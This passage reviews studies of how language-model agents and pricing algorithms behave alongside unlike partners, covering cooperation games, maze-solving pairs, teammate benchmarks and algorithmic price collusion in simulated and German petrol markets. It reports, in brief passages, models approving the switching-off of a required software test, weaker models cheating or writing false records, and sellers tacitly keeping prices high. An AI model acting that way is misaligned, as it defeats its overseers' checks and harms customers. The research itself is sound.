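| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 plays something close to tit-for-tat, GPT-5 Nano defects almost regardless of what its co-players do, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperates slightly more often with co-players that have just defected. Agents given the same record can therefore respond quite differently, and in this broad sense they use different learning rules.

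Language-model agents usually learn in a weaker sense than the agents in tournaments of Q-learning and fictitious play. The model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training, usually stay fixed during the test. Unless the agent keeps notes, it starts each game as it started the last one. Most of these tests therefore resemble those with frozen teammates and can't show what would happen if two developers kept training their models on games played against each other.

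### One maze, two half-maps

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) compares how well 32 models solve mazes alone and in pairs. Each maze is a six-by-six grid. Each agent in a pair gets a copy with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents must agree on every move before making it, and nobody tells them how to describe a cell or a direction. A third model then reads the conversation and extracts the route.

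The score is (a − b)/a, where a is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and b is the distance left when the agents stop. If the shortest path has eight steps and the agents stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75. They score below zero if they end up further from the goal than they started.

Every model first worked alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. The second condition tests whether a model can combine the half-maps, so any further drop in a pair comes from having to work with another agent. About a third of the models did significantly worse with the half-maps than with the full map. Nearly all did worse still when paired with a copy of themselves, including many that solved the mazes well alone.

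Some pairs failed because of very small misunderstandings. In one conversation between two copies of grok-3, the first gave coordinates as row and column and the second read them as column and row. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same in either order, so neither agent had an early sign of the mistake.

When two different models were paired, their score depended on which one spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and its weaker gpt-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. When o3 opened, it usually proposed a full scheme for describing the maze, but when it went second, it partly copied its partner's looser style. Davidson and colleagues also let o3 send only the first message and then replaced it with a second gpt-4.1-mini. That one message raised the score substantially over that of two gpt-4.1-minis on their own. Bringing o3 into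 a conversation that weak models had begun helped less. A test in which the candidate always opens could therefore rank models differently from one in which it always replies. Tournament organisers make algorithms swap roles for the same reason.

Mixed pairs usually scored no higher than the stronger model did with its own copy, but they sometimes scored lower than the weaker model did with its own. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini each did better with their own copies than with each other, so self-play scores could not have predicted their joint score. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports a milder pattern in the card game Hanabi, where teams with one Grok 3 Mini among o4-minis scored between the averages for all-Grok 3 Mini teams (14.9 points) and all-o4-mini teams (11.3). This evidence is preliminary and covers only one combination of models.

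### Counting only the tasks a model can do alone

A model may fail in a team because it is a poor teammate or because the task is too hard for it. Davidson and colleagues separated these causes by reporting solo scores alongside paired ones. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) separated them by scoring each model only on tasks it had first passed alone with all the facts. Their benchmark has 240 tasks, taken from sources such as accident reports, clinical cases and coding problems.

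In an invented example of this filter, model X solves 50 of 100 tasks alone and 40 of those 50 in a team, while model Y solves 90 alone and 54 of those 90 in a team. X is the better teammate by this measure, because in the team it solves 80% of the tasks it can solve alone, compared with 60% for Y. Y still completes more tasks in the team, so a manager who only wants the tasks done should pick Y. The best-response-normalised return makes a similar correction, but it adjusts for the teammate's limits, whereas the solo filter adjusts for the focal agent's.

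A drawback of the filter is that each model has its own set of tasks, and a weak model's set leaves out the hard ones. To check for this, Wu and colleagues compared every pair of entries on only the tasks that both could do alone. The entry ranked higher overall won in 294 of 300 pairs. A smaller weakness is that each model attempts each task alone only once, so a lucky pass or an unlucky failure can change which tasks count.

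In the team version, one teammate follows a script designed to cause a particular difficulty. It may push for an unsafe shortcut, withdraw when upset or fixate on a minor problem as the deadline nears. Other language models label each message from the model being tested, for instance as complying or challenging, and the label determines the script's next line. Any other teammates are unscripted models, drawn from the same three in every test. Most tasks also have a baseline version in which the scripted teammate behaves well. Every model tested scored at least 20 points lower when the teammate caused trouble, and the largest drop was 46.6 points.

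The tasks cover eight dimensions: resisting unsafe pressure, reporting misconduct, sharing information, emotional intelligence, keeping the team on track, handling conflict, taking initiative and taking over another model's work. The overall score is the unweighted average of the eight scores. Gemini 4 Argon came first among the 19 models at default settings, with 76.6, and GPT-6 Astra's eight scores average about 76.5. The two models differed much more on some individual dimensions. Astra scored 94 and Argon 67 on keeping the team on track, while Argon scored 98 and Astra 84 on taking over another model's work.

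Argon's lead also depends on how the models handle conflict, where it scored 30 and Astra 16. Without that dimension, Astra would lead by about 85 to 83. In the conflict tasks, the model and a teammate divide some resources, and the teammate threatens to walk away unless it gets its preferred split. A model scores 1 for meeting every criterion, including the best joint deal, 0.5 for holding firm without full success, and 0 for giving in. The flagship models gave in 81% of the time, but the deals they reached averaged 95% of the best joint total. In one case the model accepted a split worth 37 points when the best was worth 39. A test that scored the team's payoff, as most tests of ad hoc teamwork do, would hardly have penalised this concession.

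The script gives every model much the same difficulty, which makes the comparison fair. But the scripted teammate, like a frozen one, can't learn a better way of working from the model, or learn that the model gives in and push harder next time. The benchmark also can't show how often two real agents would create such difficulties for each other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real teams are more varied and adaptive.

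### Studies that change the group but not the learning rule

Much of the recent work on teams of language models compares one agent with several copies of the same agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all nine running on the same model. The comparison therefore varies the number of agents and their roles, but does not test the effect of mixing learning rules.

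In one job, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating more patients catches more cases but costs more, and no program could meet both the safety target and the budget. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. With the older Claude Opus 4.1, the gap was about 5 points. On a second job, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which agents tested the whole program less often and didn't fix problems outside their own part. Their software accepts a different model for each agent, so a mixed experiment would be easy to set up.

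*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares one agent serving several users with a separate agent for each user, when the users share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The results are again for one model at a time. With the shared computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30%. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

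Neither study tests a mixed group, but both show what such a test has to hold constant. If a researcher replaced one Claude agent with a team of Claude and GPT agents and got a worse result, the increase in the number of agents might fully explain it. The other agents' attitudes can matter more than their number. In an extension of their benchmark, Wu and colleagues had a teammate ask Claude Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required software test. It approved 22% of the time when the teammate asked alone, 43% when fifteen others backed the request, and 8% when the fifteen others were neutral.

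A cleaner design keeps the group the same size and changes only which model fills some of the places. *When Agents Lie* (2026) puts a minority of one model among a majority of another. One of its games is the diner's dilemma, in which a group splits a restaurant bill and each member is tempted to order the expensive dish. With the minority in the first position, Claude averaged 2.00 among GPT agents, the same as the GPT agents. Among Llama agents it averaged 5.99, about 4 more than the Llama agents. With the roles reversed, Llama averaged 0.02 among Claude agents. Position had a large effect in another game, where agents decide whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. Llama's average among Claude agents was −0.35 in the first position and 6.95 in a different placement.

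### Cross-play in games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) ran every combination of six entrants in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated version, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. The agents saw only the three most recent rounds. This left little time to learn about a co-player. The table shows the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff when all defect and 1 is the payoff when all cooperate. The last column gives the average rank by deviation rating (lower is better).

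| | Average payoff | Payoff after replicator dynamics | Deviation-rating rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.650 | 0.912 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.627 | 0.972 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.810 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.588 | 0.788 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.535 | 0.616 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.496 | 0.643 | 4.8 |

The two versions of Gemini lead on all three measures, while Claude and GPT-5.2 swap ranks on the last measure. The differences in average payoff are small compared with their margins of error, which range from about 0.12 to 0.18. Changing the conditions made far more difference than changing the model. The average over all six entrants was 0.587 when partners stayed together, at most 0.321 when agents changed partners every round and could read about each new partner's past, and 0.072 when they played only once.

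Self-play results can be badly misleading in these games. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cross-play experiment that included one small model, with 8 billion weights. In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another. Every pair that included the small model ended in mutual defection, because the small model defected and its partner then defected too.

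In competitive games, a low win rate in self-play doesn't necessarily mean that an agent plays its role badly. *SocialGym* (2026) includes Werewolf, in which a hidden minority tries to eliminate the other players without being caught. GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models but only 37% against GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini may also be good at catching werewolves, which could explain the lower figure.

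The choice of co-players also complicates Affonso's best-known result, that cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another as well as fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and strategy. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more with some opponents than with others, so the different opponents could explain part of the gap. Cooperation rates after an opponent cooperates and after an opponent defects are a better basis for comparison, and these also differ greatly between the two models.

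One study, *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026), does use different learning rules. It began with all pairings of ten models in five single-round games. The best model depended on the game. Llama 3.3 70B led in a game of competing firms but was near the bottom in Chicken, where the much smaller Granite 4.1 3B led.

They then added a selector, a learning rule that picks which model plays each round based only on its own past results, much as S++ picks among experts. Against a fixed opponent, Thompson sampling was the best selector in every game. It keeps a probability distribution for each model's average payoff, draws a random value from each distribution and picks the model with the highest draw. It beat a language model that chose by reflecting on past rounds, but did worse than always using the best single model. When the opponent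 was also a selector, versions designed for a changing opponent, such as Exp3, did no better than one designed for a fixed opponent. Each selector had only one run of 300 rounds, so a few lucky payoffs early on could have affected the rest of its run.

### Famous games and changing prompts

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model has probably been trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, so it may play what the textbooks recommend without working out the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that the game's simplicity or its frequency in the training text may be the reason.

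Researchers usually hide the game's name to keep a model from recognising it. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* leaves any mention of prisons or crimes out of its prompts, and Affonso replaces "cooperate" and "defect" with random letters. But Affonso's payoffs are still 3, 0, 5 and 1, which most accounts of Axelrod's tournaments use, so a model could recognise the game from those alone.

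Changing the payoffs is a stronger test. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) alters famous games so that the familiar answer is no longer the best one. In its version of the repeated dilemma, cooperating is always the better choice, so a model that keeps defecting is repeating the answer it remembers. Random payoff tables are another option, which Zawadzki and colleagues used for other reasons. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) trains models on fresh random tables so that they can't memorise the answers. It also reports that showing models solved examples lowered their success on games with two actions per player from 34% to 10%, which suggests that they were matching patterns instead of calculating.

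Results also depend on the prompt. In the clinic from *Worse Together*, three extra instructions raised the success rate of Claude Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. This moved the teams from below to above the single agent, which succeeded 84.3% of the time without those instructions. Such a test therefore evaluates a model together with its prompt, tools and form of memory, and a result for one combination may not hold for another.

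*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues for routine robustness checks. It keeps a ten-round prisoner's dilemma fixed and varies the persona, instruction wording and memory format, with 30 runs per condition. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a similar design. In both, the agent plays against either four fixed strategies or another agent with the same configuration. A mixed-group version would also pair agents with different prompts, since separate designers are unlikely to write the same prompt.

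### Related models and short-lived versions

Entrants from one developer may be very similar. Affonso's four flagship Claude models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, and two of the six entrants in *CoopEval* are the same Gemini model with reasoning switched on and off. Including several similar models in a pool can distort a ranking, just as including copies does. But models in the same family can also behave very differently. In Mammadli and colleagues' games of Chicken, Granite 4.1 8B dared 96% of the time, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. The evaluator has to look at how related models behave before deciding whether to count them as one entrant or several.

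Developers also replace their models quickly, and the new version may play quite differently. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. (Affonso mistakenly writes that a company switching to GPT-5 Mini would see it defect 33 times as often. Cooperation fell by a factor of 33 between GPT-4o Mini and the smaller GPT-5 Nano, whereas the switch to GPT-5 Mini only raised defection from about half of all choices to about 94%.) Old results therefore provide little evidence about a successor, even one with nearly the same name. For this reason, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies an earlier study's protocol to newer models, replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

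Some services switch to a cheaper model in the middle of a job when a task looks easy. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of changing models by giving flagship models sessions in which a weaker model had already cheated or written a false record. The flagship models handled 81% of these sessions properly, compared with 97% when they began the same tasks themselves.

Nobody can repeat a test of a commercial model if the model becomes unavailable, whereas researchers can still run Q-learning from the 1990s. Wu and colleagues had to leave Qwen 3.7 Max off their leaderboard because its provider had changed the terms on which it offered the model. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep their files. All ten of Mammadli and colleagues' models are open-weight, so later researchers can test new entrants against the same co-players.

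## Evidence from markets with different pricing algorithms

In some markets, separately built learning algorithms already interact without prior agreement. A seller's pricing program may respond to its own sales and to rivals' prices while the rivals' programs do the same. All sellers gain if prices stay high, but each can gain more for a while by undercutting the others, much as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation between the programs harms customers by keeping prices high.

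### From competitive to monopoly profit

Researchers score these markets against two benchmarks. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of the one-round pricing game, and the monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' total profit. The usual score is

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

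In the four-seller market that Lee (2026) uses in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, each seller makes a profit of 0.08 per round when all charge the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 when all charge the monopoly price of 2.05. If one seller cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05, that seller earns 0.34 and the others earn 0.08 each.

A low score can result from very high prices as well as low ones. If all four sellers charge 3.00, which is more than a monopolist would charge, so many customers stop buying that each seller earns only about 0.03 and the score is about −0.4. A study therefore needs to report prices as well as scores.

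*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated markets in which every seller used Q-learning. The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished undercutting with a period of lower prices, then gradually returned to cooperation. The result held when costs or demand differed between sellers and when the number of sellers changed, but every seller in these variations still used Q-learning.

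Economists disagree about why learning algorithms reach high prices. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2024), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, cite work in which Q-learners reached high prices even though they kept no record of past prices and so could not punish a rival. They also cite work in which enough random exploration eliminated the high prices. Some economists reserve the word "collusion" for strategies that reward high prices and punish undercutting. Others use it whenever learning algorithms reach high prices without being programmed to, as does the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

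### Simple learners with unlike rivals

Bichler and colleagues paired four algorithms that learn only from the profits their own prices bring: Exp3, Thompson sampling, UCB-T (a version of UCB), and ε-greedy, which usually picks the price with the best average profit and sometimes picks one at random. Each pair played in five two-seller markets, with ten runs of 250,000 rounds per market.

The only pair to reach high prices was two copies of UCB-T, and its prices varied widely between runs. The mixed pairs ended close to the competitive price, although UCB-T with ε-greedy stayed slightly above it. Bichler and colleagues tested Q-learning separately for 3 million rounds, and it also reached high prices mostly when paired with a copy of itself.

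Earlier work on UCB suggests that two copies reach high prices because they explore the same prices at the same time. UCB-T chooses at random only to break ties, so two copies with similar records tend to make the same choices. When one copy tries a low price, the other usually does too, so the first gains little from it. Two copies of CJAL come to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma for much the same reason.

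Sellers using different algorithms can also keep prices above the competitive level. Prices stayed noticeably above that level when UCB-T competed with UCB1, which calculates the bonus for rarely tried actions differently. In ten-seller markets that mixed UCB-T with Exp3, prices stayed high only when most of the sellers used UCB-T.

Bichler and colleagues also prove that if every seller uses a mean-based algorithm, the kind that a planner can sometimes exploit, prices in three standard types of symmetric market converge to the competitive price or close to it. The result covers some mixed groups because the sellers can use different mean-based algorithms. They can also enter at different times.

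The theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes. In simulations with Exp3 and with Thompson sampling, a second seller entered after 50,000 of the 250,000 rounds, when the first seller had already learned to charge a high price. Prices had not fully returned to the competitive level by the end.

### Language models as sellers

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model sellers in a two-seller market with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of about $1.92. The prompts told patient sellers to value future profits and short-sighted sellers to consider only the current round. The table shows averages over ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

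| Sellers | Price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted models | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| One sees its rival's past prices, one does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | $1.78 | 21% |
| Patient model with frozen Q-learner | $1.51 | 2% |
| Patient model with Q-learner that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |

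Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience disrupt coordination. But the mixed pair's price is about halfway between the prices of the two matched pairs, as one would expect if each short-sighted seller lowered the price by a similar amount. The result on data access is open to a similar explanation, because the experiments don't include a pair in which neither seller sees its rival's prices.

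The pairs with Q-learning are a more direct test of different learning rules. Each Q-learner had first trained with another Q-learner. Neither kind of mixed pair settled on a stable price, and Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learner could not interpret the language model's signals of cooperation. The Q-learner may also have had too little time to adapt, since 1,000 rounds is very few for Q-learning. The table also exaggerates the difference, because for pairs that did not settle it gives the lower of the two final prices instead of their average.

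Lee varied the mix more systematically, using inexpensive models from four developers in a four-seller market. The sellers could not communicate and did not know the demand formula, but each saw all four prices and its own sales and profit from the previous 20 rounds. Lee ran each mix 20 times for 200 rounds and scored the last 50 rounds of each run. Each cell in the table shows the profit score of the row model's sellers when that model ran two sellers and the column's model ran the other two. Where the row and column match, one model ran all four.

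| | With Gemini | With Claude | With DeepSeek | With GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Claude | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| GPT | 0.17 | −0.32 | −0.48 | −0.15 |

Results from single-model markets did not predict results from mixed markets well. Gemini and Claude together averaged 0.92, higher than either did in single-model markets. Claude and DeepSeek together averaged 0.33, below the midpoint of their single-model scores. The market with one seller of each kind averaged only 0.02. Across all runs, mixed markets averaged 0.31 and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that was not statistically significant. On Lee's main test, no particular mix had a significant effect after correction for the number of comparisons. Gemini and GPT together averaged 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in the ten Lee collected the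 next day.

Opening prices help explain the pattern. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices usually fell during the first 30 rounds, and then both models largely stopped reacting. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut Gemini, Gemini lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time. Prices could therefore stay high without the consistent punishment that Calvano and colleagues found among Q-learners.

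When GPT ran all four sellers, prices averaged 2.62, well above the monopoly price, and never settled. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included GPT, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without it.

In Lee's markets with two different models, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. When paired with Gemini, for example, DeepSeek charged about six cents less and took a larger share of the profit. Lee writes that the models rank in the same order in the market with all four, but Claude scored higher there than DeepSeek (0.16 versus 0.12). Lee concludes that the model that raises the price gains less than the models that follow it.

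Gemini can still be a good choice for a seller. Against DeepSeek, it scores 0.59, which is less than DeepSeek's 0.87 but more than any other model scores against DeepSeek. Gemini is also the best choice against Claude and GPT, while Claude is the best choice against Gemini. Like tit-for-tat in Axelrod's tournaments, Gemini can earn a high total without beating its rival. However, the table can't show what a single seller would gain by switching models, because each model always ran at least two sellers.

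### When one seller reacts faster

Sellers can also differ in how often they change their prices. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) found that some online retailers change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) uses a model to show how a faster seller can use its speed to raise prices even if its rival considers only current profits.

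Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If they set prices simultaneously, the competitive price is 2/3 and each earns about 0.44. Now suppose one seller's program instantly matches the price of the other, slower seller. The slower seller then knows that it will earn p · (1 − p/2) if it charges p. Its earnings are highest at the monopoly price of 1, where each seller earns 0.5. The slower seller raises its price only because undercutting no longer wins customers from its rival.

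Brown and MacKay show that the slow seller can end up charging more than the competitive price even if it doesn't know about the program and only adjusts its own price in whichever direction raises its profit. The fast seller is in effect shaping how its rival learns. With other reaction rules, the fast seller can earn more than its share of monopoly profit, and customers can be worse off than under open collusion.

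Who gains depends on the kind of advantage a seller has. In the model, a seller that commits to a rule without being faster than its rival can raise prices, but the rival gets most of the gain. Gemini is in a similar position in Lee's markets. A speed advantage shifts profit towards the faster seller.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied the spread of pricing software among German petrol stations, which began on a large scale in 2017. They had detailed price records but no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four habits:

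- how many times a day a station changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to rivals' price changes;
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how it responded to local weather.

For each habit, the researchers found the week when the evidence of a break was strongest. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, report in a summary with the same title that about 20% of stations met this test. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, around the time the software became widely available.

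Stations did not adopt pricing algorithms at random. A station might have adopted one because its market was changing in ways that would have affected its margin anyway. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to indicate whether headquarters was encouraging adoption. They then estimated the effect of adoption using only the variation in adoption that this share predicted.

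By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average. For a station with a margin of 10 cents per litre, that would be an extra 1.5 cents per litre. Margins rose only at stations that had local competitors.

When markets with two and three stations were analyzed together, margins rose only if every station adopted a pricing algorithm. Clark and Ershov put the increase at almost 40% compared with markets where no station adopted one. Assad's earlier working paper estimated the effect separately for two-station markets and found no change if one station adopted and a 28% increase if both did. It also put the overall effect at 9% instead of 15%, so the estimate depends on the version of the analysis.

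### Competing explanations

Margins did not rise at stations that adopted the software but had no local competitors. If the software raised margins elsewhere only by predicting demand better, without affecting competition, margins at these stations should have risen too. In markets where all stations adopted the software, stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This fits a strategy of matching or punishing price cuts, but it does not show whether the programs learned the strategy or their developers built it in.

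The stations may also have been using the same program. According to Harrington (2024), stations in Germany widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. A market where both stations adopted may therefore have been closer to self-play than to competition between different algorithms. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) finds in a theoretical model that customers are worse off when firms' algorithms are more correlated. The German data don't show which program each station used, so they can't be used to test this explanation. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to find out which programs are in use.

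The lack of an increase when only some stations adopted is harder to reconcile with two other theories. *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition* (Harrington, 2020) presents a model in which software from an outside developer weakens competition even with one adopter, and more so with several. In Brown and MacKay's model, a single fast seller can also raise prices. They cite a study by Byrne and colleagues of another petrol market, where a legal settlement stopped one retailer from reacting quickly to its rivals. The study found that unequal pricing speeds raised prices. The German adopters may have lacked the right reaction rule or a large enough speed advantage, but the price data can't show whether they did.

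The estimates also depend on two assumptions. The first is that a change in a station's pricing habits means it adopted the software. A station that changed its habits for another reason, such as a new manager, could be mistaken for an adopter, and a real adopter whose pricing changed little could be missed. The second, which the brand-level measure requires, is that a brand's adoption affects a station's margin only through the software. If a brand changed its general pricing policy at the same time, the estimate would include the effect of both changes.

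Even so, unlike in the simulations, real money was at stake in the petrol study and the sellers faced their actual competitors. The study measures what happened when stations adopted pricing software, not how one learning algorithm performed compared with another. Lee could replace two DeepSeek sellers with two Claude sellers and run the market again, but researchers can't rerun a German town's petrol market from 2017 with a different program at one station.
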